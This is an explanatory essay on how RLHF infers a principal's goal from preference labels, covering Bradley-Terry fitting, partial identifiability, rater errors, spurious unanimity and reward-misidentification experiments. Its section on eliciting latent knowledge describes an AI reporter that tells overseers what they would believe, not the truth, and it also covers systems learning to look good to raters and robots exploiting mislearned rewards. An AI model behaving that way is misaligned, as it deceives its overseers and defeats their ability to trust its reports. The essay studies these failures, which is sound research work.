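# Inferring what a principal wants from feedback given for different reasons

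## What is being inferred, and why do raters' reasons matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise a good answer but cannot write a formula for one. People compare answers, a statistical model turns the comparisons into a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF is now one component of post-training, the many-stage process that makes a raw language model useful. Leading developers still collect comparisons from people. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

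The principal is the person or organisation whose goal the system should serve. Raters, who judge the system's outputs, may be paid contractors, users, or other models standing in for people, and a rater may or may not be the principal. Each judgement produces a preference label, a record of which of two outputs the rater judged better. The developer uses these labels to try to infer the intended goal, which is the standard the principal wants the system to meet, including in cases no rater has seen. But a label records only the verdict, not the reason for it. People can reach the same verdict for several reasons, and each reason implies a different goal in other cases. The developer can therefore infer the wrong goal even if every rater was careful and every label is right.

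### From comparisons to a trained system

The usual method has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single score. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 towards higher scores. No rater looks at the answers in this last step, so if the reward model favours the wrong goal,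 GPT-3 learns that goal.

What connects labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt and $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$. The model assumes that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give $A$ a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

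Nobody observes the scores themselves. The developer looks for the scoring function that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. If the reward model puts the preferred answer two points ahead, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the preferred answer two points behind, the comparison adds about 2.13. Training thus pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order. Neither the rater nor the reason appears anywhere in the expression. In a statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spell out the assumption behind this: all raters share one preference mechanism, and it makes no difference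 who supplied the label.

The final step does not maximise the score alone. With $\pi$ for the chatbot's distribution over answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the distribution it started from, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalises drift from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues explain that a chatbot free to drift may exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model without getting any better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that skips the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best chatbot under this objective already implies a reward, which is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when this expression is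 put into the Bradley-Terry loss, so the developer can train the chatbot on the labels directly.

Raters' comparisons strongly affect how a system behaves. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. It is therefore important to know what goal the comparisons convey.

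### One verdict, three goals

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. Answer A says in two sentences that ibuprofen can weaken some of these drugs and that the person should check with a pharmacist first. Answer B is five paragraphs long, wrongly says that ibuprofen affects none of them, and doesn't suggest checking. Three raters all prefer A, one because it is accurate, one because it is short, and one because it is cautious.

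Each answer gets a 1 or a 0 for accuracy, brevity and caution, in that order. A gets $(1,1,1)$ and B gets $(0,0,0)$, so the feature difference $d$ between them is $(1,1,1)$. We assume an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, $r = w\cdot\phi$. Liu and colleagues use the same linear form, which makes fitting a reward model a logistic regression on feature differences. The accuracy rater's goal has weights $(1,0,0)$, the brevity rater's $(0,1,0)$ and the caution rater's $(0,0,1)$. The difference in score between A and B is $w\cdot d$, which is 1 under all three goals.

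The goals imply different preferences for another pair of answers. Let C be a long, accurate answer and D a short, inaccurate one, both equally cautious. The feature difference is $(1,-1,0)$, and the gaps are 1, −1 and 0.

| Goal | Chance of preferring A to B | Chance of preferring C to D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| Brevity | 73% | 27% |
| Caution | 73% | 50% |

The goals predict the same verdict on the first pair with the same frequency, so a million more labels on pairs like A and B would favour none of them. This follows from the arithmetic here, but showing what labels can settle in general requires a proof. Even if every rater labelled correctly, a chatbot trained towards the brevity goal would give a patient a short, false answer.

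Real raters rarely care about only one quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes how a person choosing between answers weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the model receives one signal with no breakdown. In the notation above, a single rater might have weights of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. These also add up to 1, so this rater too prefers A with a probability of 73%.

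The example also works with a real pair of answers. Liu and colleagues reproduce one from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct, hedged and much longer. On the three features the difference is $(1,-1,1)$. This label counts against the brevity goal but fits accuracy and caution equally well. It would also fit a simple preference for long answers.

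### Which differences the data show

Two raters who judge the same pair can agree or differ on the verdict and on the reason for it, which gives four combinations.

| Verdict | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both prefer A because it is accurate |
| Same | Different | Both prefer A, one for accuracy and one for brevity |
| Different | Different | One prefers C for accuracy, the other D for brevity |
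| Different | Same | Both judge C and D by accuracy, but one believes D's false claim |

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an analyst with an ordinary dataset typically has the prompt, the candidate answers and the label, often with a timestamp. The cases in the top two rows of the table leave identical records. Those in the bottom two leave a visible conflict, but the analyst can't tell from the record which of the two it is. The conflict is visible only if two people judged the same pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. Where they measured agreement between raters, it was about 73%, a figure that counts matching verdicts regardless of the raters' reasons.

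Some datasets have also hidden the conflicts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the original release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, gave only the mean of five raters' scores. A later update added the individual scores. Besides asking raters for a verdict, Ouyang and colleagues had them flag whether an answer made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss doesn't use these flags.

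Telling the top two rows apart requires asking for reasons. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) did so in a different task in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. Their annotators read a photo caption and decided whether a given sentence was true, false or undetermined, then made the same decision from the photo itself, explaining their answer each time. Of 850 pairs of explanations, both the label and the reason changed in 414, neither changed in 234, only the label changed in 14, and 31 were unclear. In the other 157, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. For instance, one annotator twice judged a sentence about a girl to be false, first because the girl was playing and not learning a new program, and then because her parents were not in the picture.

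All four combinations occur. But this study compares each person's judgments with and without new evidence, and only on items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, so its proportions don't show how often two raters of the same chatbot answer differ in their reasons.

### Errors and opposed wishes

Raters also disagree because they misread, get tired or click at random. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The other choices were not necessarily all careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes labels that reflect a stable preference, labels that reflect a weak preference the question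 itself may have helped to form, and labels that reflect no preference, where the rater had no reason that a reward model could infer.

Carelessness and a difference of reasons behave differently in the mathematics. A common way to allow for unreliable raters, which Liu and colleagues describe, gives each rater $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$ (unrelated to the penalty strength above) and keeps one shared score:

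$$P_j(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[\,r(x,A)-r(x,B)\,]\big).$$

A rater with $\beta_j$ near zero chooses almost at random. No shared score and choice of reliabilities in this formula can fit both the accuracy rater and the brevity rater. Both tend to prefer A to B, so their reliabilities must have the same sign, but they lean in opposite directions on C and D, which requires opposite signs. More labels will average out random slips, but the brevity rater will still lean towards D after ten thousand comparisons.

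A rater's mistakes are not always easy to distinguish from the rater's goals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. This rater means to judge accuracy, but the mistake consistently favors confident answers, so the labels look just like those of a rater whose goal is to reward confidence.

Opposed preferences are a different case. If one person wants short answers and another wants long ones, their weights on brevity have opposite signs, say $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$, and they will tend to disagree about A and B straight away. The three raters in the medication example need not be opposed. They might all agree that an answer should be accurate, brief and cautious. Their reasons for choosing differ, but the difference doesn't show until a question forces them to trade one of these qualities against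 another.

### Whose goal counts

Has the brevity rater done anything wrong? That depends on whether the rater is standing in for somebody else.

Anthropic says its post-training aims at an assistant that behaves in line with the values in Claude's published constitution. When raters' labels serve an aim like this, the principal sets the standard. A rater who picks A only because it is short has given a useful label by luck, and the same habit produces a bad label on C and D. There is a right answer to what the rater should have been looking for, and other people's labels, or the principal's own, can be evidence about it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In one of them, raters merely extend the designers' own judgement, so the designers can overrule any label they think mistaken.

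In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, the 87 participants whose judgements remained after filtering chose the answer they would prefer to receive. If a participant wants a short answer, that preference is part of what the system should serve. Such labels may not reflect a single goal, so someone has to decide what to estimate. Liu and colleagues list the options: an average over everyone, a separate goal for each subgroup or person, or some robust aggregate. Choosing among them is partly a question of fairness, which can't be settled by collecting more data.

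Commercial practice mixes the two cases. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user wanted, and warned that the guess could be wrong because the contractors had not written the prompts. They also acknowledged that the result reflected the researchers, who wrote the instructions, and the customers, whose prompts made up the data. Four years later, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user is asking for, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Under one of their guides, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately, and read as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The three raters in the medication example could all follow that guide and choose A for different reasons. One might choose it because it is accurate,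 another because two sentences are clearer than five paragraphs, and the third because sending a patient to a pharmacist is helpful.

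## What can the labels alone reveal about the goal?

Some goals produce the same preference labels, so a developer couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited labels from raters who made no mistakes. A goal is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one candidate, apart from differences that don't matter. Which differences matter depends on how the developer will use the goal.

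### Goals that produce the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put this in a general form. Write $R$ for a reward function, which is any rule that scores behaviour, and $f(R)$ for the data that raters with that reward function would supply in unlimited quantity. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. A learner that fits the data perfectly may settle on any member of the group that contains the true one, and more data of the same kind will not narrow the choice. Now write $g(R)$ for whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the chatbot that scores best under it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

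$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

In words, every member of a group must lead to the same chatbot.

The labels cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every score, but this ambiguity is harmless. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can even differ between prompts without changing the labels. It raises the training objective by the same amount whatever the chatbot does, so it does not affect the chatbot that the developer trains. Scores of 11 and 10 for the two ibuprofen answers lead to the same chatbot as scores of 1 and 0.

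The same ambiguity does harm if the developer uses the scores to filter answers. A filter that withholds every answer scoring below 5 would pass both ibuprofen answers in the first case and block both in the second. *ResponseRank* (2025) also warns that labels support comparisons only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If raters have compared poems only with other poems, the scores are no basis for ranking a poem above a piece of code.

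Absolute judgements can provide information that comparisons can't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which each answer's score varies around a mean, with its own spread. Doubling all the means and spreads changes no preference probability, so comparisons can't determine both. The paper proves that also knowing how often each answer's score exceeds each of two fixed thresholds is enough to determine them. For instance, if an answer scores above 0 in 84% of cases and above 1 in 50%, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

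### What comparisons reveal at best

Skalse and colleagues study sequences of steps, such as a robot's movements. A trajectory is one whole sequence, and its score is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A chatbot answering one prompt is the special case with a single step. The results depend on whether the raters make random mistakes.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters make mistakes more often when the two scores are close. If such raters compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, down to single steps, their labels determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories from the starting point, the labels don't determine the rewards of unreachable steps. They also don't determine how reward is spread along the path, since it can move earlier or later as long as every complete trajectory's total changes by the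 same amount. Neither ambiguity affects which behaviour is best in that environment.

Raters who never make mistakes reveal less about the goal than raters who sometimes do. Someone who chooses $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time shows that the gap between them is one point, and someone who chooses it 95% of the time shows that the gap is three. A rater who always chooses the better answer would choose $A$ 100% of the time in both cases, so the labels would show that $A$ is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that such labels never determine the scale of the rewards. In some environments the labels determine almost everything else, but in others they are consistent with any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

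For a chatbot, losing only the scale of the scores is a small problem, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving the penalty strength $\beta$, which the developer has to tune anyway. Losing the distances between scores is worse. Suppose three outcomes score 0, 1 and 10 under one goal and 0, 9 and 10 under another. A consistent rater ranks them identically under both. But if the choice is between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two, the coin toss is better under the first goal (an average of 5 against 1) and the middle outcome is better under the second (9 against 5). An agent that can't be certain of the results of its actions regularly faces such choices.

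The favourable results for noisy raters assume unlimited labels, with many verdicts on every pair, and errors that follow the assumed formula exactly. They also assume one reward function behind all the labels, which fails when raters with different standards share a dataset. OpenAI's InstructGPT data has only one verdict on most pairs, so a 73 to 27 split between raters can't be observed directly on those pairs, and the reward model has to infer it from similar ones. Despite these limits, the two-step method is still used. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies it to feedback with four possible verdicts, first working out which rewards produce the same comparisons and then what a learner can guarantee despite the ambiguity.

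Coverage is the condition that fails most often. Skalse and colleagues note that if the training and deployment environments allow very different situations, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's own tendencies. The linear model of the ibuprofen example shows why.

### Comparisons that never separate two qualities

Let the score be $r=w\cdot\phi$, as before, and let $d_1,\dots,d_n$ be the feature differences in the pairs that raters have judged. The probability of each label depends on the weights only through $w\cdot d_i$. Let $S$ be the subspace that these differences span, meaning everything one can build by adding and rescaling them. Take any vector $v$ at right angles to $S$. Then

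$$(w+v)\cdot d_i=w\cdot d_i+v\cdot d_i=w\cdot d_i\qquad\text{for every } i,$$

so $w$ and $w+v$ give every label the same probability and have exactly the same loss. Liu and colleagues state the general rule: comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that affect differences in reward.

For a new pair with feature difference $d'$, the gap under the altered weights is $w\cdot d'+v\cdot d'$. If $d'$ lies in $S$, the second term is zero and the old labels determine the answer. If $d'$ lies outside $S$, some $v$ makes the second term non-zero, and rescaling that $v$ can give the term any value, so the old labels place no limit on the answer.

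In the medication example, raters have judged only pairs with the difference $(1,1,1)$, and they choose A 73% of the time. Any weights that add up to 1 fit these choices perfectly. The new pair compares a long, accurate answer C with a short, inaccurate answer D, and its difference is $(1,-1,0)$.

| Weights on accuracy, brevity, caution | Chance of preferring A to B | Chance of preferring C to D |
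|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| $(3,-2,0)$ | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| $(-2,3,0)$ | 0.73 | 0.01 |

The first three rows are the goals of the three raters. The last two are goals that nobody in the example holds, but they fit the labels just as well.

Adding a different kind of pair can narrow down the weights when adding more pairs of the same kind cannot. Suppose raters also judge pairs like the one about South Africa's president, where the better answer was accurate and cautious but longer, with a difference of $(1,-1,1)$. If they prefer it 73% of the time, the weights must satisfy both $w_1+w_2+w_3=1$ and $w_1-w_2+w_3=1$. Subtracting the equations gives $w_2=0$, so brevity has no weight, but the split between accuracy and caution is still unknown. A third set of pairs, comparing accurate but incautious answers with inaccurate but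 cautious ones, would determine the split. Three weights require three independent differences, and with those the labels determine the goal completely, as long as the features include everything the raters care about.

Real reward models have far more than three features. Liu and colleagues list internal representations that a reward model could score, with 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. Two qualities rarely coincide perfectly in real data, so the labels usually contain some evidence about each direction, though it may be very weak. The number of labels needed to estimate a weight with a given precision grows with the inverse square of the variation in that direction. If brevity and accuracy differ by a hundredth as much, separating their effects takes about ten thousand times as many labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*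 (2026) concludes from results of this kind that RLHF can produce useful systems, but that the reward behind them is only partly identified and depends on which comparisons the data cover.

### How the learner breaks the tie

Training has to end with some set of weights, so when the labels don't choose between goals, the training procedure does. With pairs of a single kind, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is

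$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=-\big(0.73-\sigma(w\cdot d)\big)\,d.$$

Every update moves the weights only along $d$. If training starts from zero, it ends at the smallest weights that fit the labels, $w=d/\lVert d\rVert^2$. For $d=(1,1,1)$ these are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and the model rates C and D equally.

Now suppose the raters and their verdicts stay the same, but the developer measures brevity in a smaller unit, so that the same difference in length counts as 3. The observed difference becomes $(1,3,1)$, and the smallest fit is $\tfrac{1}{11}(1,3,1)$. Brevity now accounts for nine elevenths of A's lead over B. The difference between C and D becomes $(1,-3,0)$, the gap is $(1-9)/11\approx-0.73$, and the model picks the short, false answer 67% of the time.

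The final weights also depend on where training starts. If training begins from weights $w_0$, it ends at $w_0$ plus some multiple of $d$, so the part of $w_0$ perpendicular to $d$ doesn't change. Reward models normally start from a pretrained language model, so their starting weights reflect what that model has learned.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two open language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. They scored every word in each model's vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". With one dataset of about 77,000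 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training and then levelled off without closing. With another, it largely disappeared at around 100,000 comparisons. But in a further test, reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

The first labels had been too few in the cases where more labels closed the gap, so the goal was not strictly unidentifiable there. Where the gap remained, the data may not have covered the relevant comparisons, though other features of the training could also explain it. One-word replies are also a narrow test of a reward model, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar effect with longer outputs. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the models by training data.

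### Goals and errors

A rater's choices depend on their mistakes as well as their goal. Better coverage doesn't help with this problem, though it would solve the earlier ones.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows how the person would act in every situation, so watching longer doesn't help. Without assumptions about the planner, an agent that pursues the goal it has inferred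 may fall short of the best possible result, judged by the person's real goal, by at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour would.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by assuming a planner: raters tend to choose the answer that is better by their own standard. Reversing the assumption gives

$$\sigma\big(w\cdot d\big)=\sigma\big((-1)\,(-w)\cdot d\big).$$

The left side describes a rater with goal $w$ who usually picks the better answer, and the right side describes a rater with the opposite goal who usually picks the worse one. Both label every pair with the same probabilities, so the labels give us no reason to dismiss the second rater. We do so because of what we believe about people.

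Labels alone can fail to separate what the principal wants from ordinary rater biases, such as a preference for a confident tone. Let $a$ be the difference in accuracy between two answers and $b$ the difference in how confident they sound, and suppose raters choose the first answer with probability $\sigma(a+b)$. Even labels on every possible pair would determine only the sum $a+b$, so we couldn't tell from them whether the principal should train on $a+b$ or on $a$ alone.

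The developer can make progress by assuming something about the raters' errors. For example, if it assumes that raters who have checked an answer against a reference book are no longer swayed by the answer's tone, it can estimate the bias by comparing their labels with those of raters who haven't checked. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge one another's wishes and lapses, and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

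### Answers that are good and answers that look good

Raters can penalize only the faults they notice, so the goal behind their labels could be "is good" or "looks good to the rater". These two goals predict the same labels wherever the raters judge correctly.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this problem using an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond, and one part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show. The developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases in which people are sure of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers using the predictor's information about the vault. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the video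 would believe. The two give identical answers on the training cases, so they have identical loss. Their answers differ when a thief fakes the video so well that nobody can tell. The predictor has to represent the tampering to predict the video, so the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

For a reward model, the corresponding features are accuracy and apparent accuracy. As long as raters catch every mistake, the two features take the same value on every pair, so the labels can't determine how to divide the weight between them. If raters sometimes miss a mistake, the labels favour the wrong goal. For example, in pairs where a false answer fools the raters, they might choose it 73% of the time. "Looks good" predicts that figure, and "is good" predicts 27%. Each vote for the false answer then multiplies the odds in favour of "looks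 good" by about 2.7, and each vote against it divides them by the same number. After ten such labels, the odds have typically shifted by a factor of about 100. Christiano and colleagues make the same observation about the vault. If the people who label the data ever err, training favours the reporter that copies their errors.

### Can simplicity or prior knowledge decide?

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and generally choose the simplest. It seems natural to do the same with goals, since "give accurate answers" is a more sensible explanation of the labels than $(3,-2,0)$.

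Preferring simpler goals rules out many odd ones, but it doesn't reliably select the intended one. It may favor brevity, which a few lines of code can measure, over accuracy about drug interactions, which takes medical knowledge to judge. Even the size of the weights, a common stand-in for complexity, depends on how somebody chose to write the features down, as the change of unit in the brevity example shows.

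Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem is general. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone with a program for a person's behaviour can easily turn it into a degenerate explanation, such as "this person wants nothing and simply behaves this way", so such explanations are close to the minimum length. A realistic account of the person's wants and biases, they argue, needs much more information.

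That last step is the weak one, and the paper presents it only as a conjecture. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might represent what the person wants and how they err, in which case the realistic account would be about as short as any other, even if it were long in absolute terms. The argument about opposite goals is stronger. Negating both the planner and the reward function takes only a short addition to the program. If the addition takes two bits, a preference for simplicity makes the reversed goal four times less likely, and no observed behaviour will ever change those odds. A factor of four is too small when the error would mean pursuing the opposite of what somebody wants, so excluding the reversed goal depends on the assumption that people mostly try to get what they want.

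Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the direct translator. They first considered penalising complexity. The human simulator needs a model of how people think, whose size is fixed. The translator must connect human concepts to the predictor's, which can require a more complex reporter if the predictor is large and its concepts are strange. Penalising computation time looked better to them, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they could still describe cases in which the simulator is faster. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses further proposals, including a reward for reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers for picking a plausible story. These are all worst-case arguments,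 which show that a penalty can fail without estimating how often it would.

Prior knowledge is a better candidate than simplicity. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, including medical advice and complaints about bad medical advice, and presumably represents that patients want true answers. Accuracy may therefore be an easy goal for it to learn, and I expect this to settle many everyday cases correctly. But the model also learns from this text what people find convincing, which makes "looks good to the rater" easy to learn too. Christian and colleagues also show that prior knowledge varies with the base model, so two developers using the same labels can end up with models that have different goals, and they can't determine from the labels which goal is right.

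Stronger guarantees need assumptions about the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a learner can recover the features that determine the reward under certain conditions. One condition is that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently but the link between the relevant features and the reward stays the same. In the medication example, that would mean collecting some data where accurate answers are short and some where they are long.

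### Experiments with misidentified rewards

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out an early systematic test in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. Each task had a known true reward, and they used it to generate 52,326 preference labels. They trained a reward model on the labels, trained a robot on the reward model, and compared that robot with one trained on the true reward.

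| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task the reward model scored the failing robot above the successful one. The failing robot was doing what it was rewarded for, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain its failure.

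In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. Getting closer to the mouth therefore looked almost the same as moving as far as possible in the direction of the head, and the reward model learned to reward the second. The trained robot pushed the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

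Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. Noisier labels made the robots much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Hiding the food from the feeding task's reward model cut success from 97% to 4%, though a robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. Penalising the robot for straying from the situations in the training data, much as chatbot developers penalise drift, made performance worse.

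The networks were small and had no pretraining, and simulated raters supplied the labels, so the failure rates don't carry over to chatbots. The goal also wasn't always strictly unidentifiable. Removing the irrelevant inputs from the reaching task also slightly raised accuracy on new pairs, so the labels contained some evidence against the wrong reward. The problem with testing does carry over, because a developer who checks a reward model on more pairs of the same kind is checking it where the rival goals agree.

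Later work has found the same failure in other settings. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate coincidences. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops, so still water coincides with having reached the goal. They ran each method five times with different random seeds. A method's average result depended mostly on how many of its runs learned the spurious goal, so chance in training could determine which goal a run learned. Choosing the comparisons more carefully helped somewhat, but the statistical evidence was modest. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still reports the problem when irrelevant features accompany preferred behaviour, and proposes having raters state their reasons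 as a remedy.

Reward models for chatbots show a milder version of this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same preference dataset, in which certain surface features were somewhat more common in the preferred answers. It then varied those features in answers and compared the models' choices with people's. The models often relied on the features more than people did, so a modest tendency in the labels could become a strong one in the scores.

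## How much does agreement between raters prove?

When every rater prefers the same answer, the label looks like the most reliable one in the dataset. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum requirement that if all raters prefer one answer to another, the reward model should give the preferred answer the higher score. A model that can score each answer separately meets this requirement because it ranks answers as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would. But if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the medication example, the best-fitting weights sometimes reverse a unanimous preference because they also have to fit all the other comparisons.

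Halpern and colleagues regard this as ignoring "the strongest possible consensus signal". Some economists and philosophers dispute the signal's strength, arguing that people can agree on a choice for reasons that give their agreement no weight.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

According to the Pareto principle in economics, a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to applying the principle without considering why people agree. He calls agreement on a preference without agreement on the reasons "spurious unanimity". In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge built to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear, and expect the bridge to bring in enough trade to end it. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and expect the bridge to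 bring only a little convenience.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example with numbers. Two gentlemen can fight a duel to the death or back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If a gentleman thinks he will win with probability $p$, he prefers to fight when

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-5)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{5}{6}\approx 83\%.$$

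Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer the duel. They agree on this because they want opposite outcomes and hold contradictory beliefs about who will win. Their chances of winning can't both be 85%, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Whoever wins, the values for the two of them add up to −4, compared with 0 if they both go home.

Two raters can prefer the same reply while wanting opposite things. Suppose both prefer a reply about a drug because it includes a long warning. One wants people to avoid the drug and thinks the warning will put them off. The other wants people to feel free to take it and thinks the warning will reassure them. If a trial showed which effect the warning has on readers, one of the two raters would stop preferring that reply.

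Mongin's argument against the Pareto principle starts from the claim that a bare preference is not a reason for a group to do anything. Someone deciding for the group needs reasons, and under the Pareto principle those can come only from its members. If the members' reasons conflict, the decider has to work out whose are right, and knowing that everyone wants the bridge doesn't help with that. The bridge may still be a good idea. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues argue that the gentlemen's agreement can't justify the duel, but they don't argue that the duel shouldn't take place.

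Mongin thinks the problem can arise even when nobody is uncertain. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the first effect and put up with the second, while the sentimentalists do the reverse. Both groups support the bridge, but anyone who endorses it has to side with one group's reasons or the other's.

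His definition covers more cases than this argument does. The three raters preferred the short, accurate, cautious reply about ibuprofen for different reasons, so under his definition their agreement is spurious. But their reasons don't conflict. A principal who cares about accuracy, brevity and caution can accept all three, and together they make a stronger case for that reply than any one rater gave.

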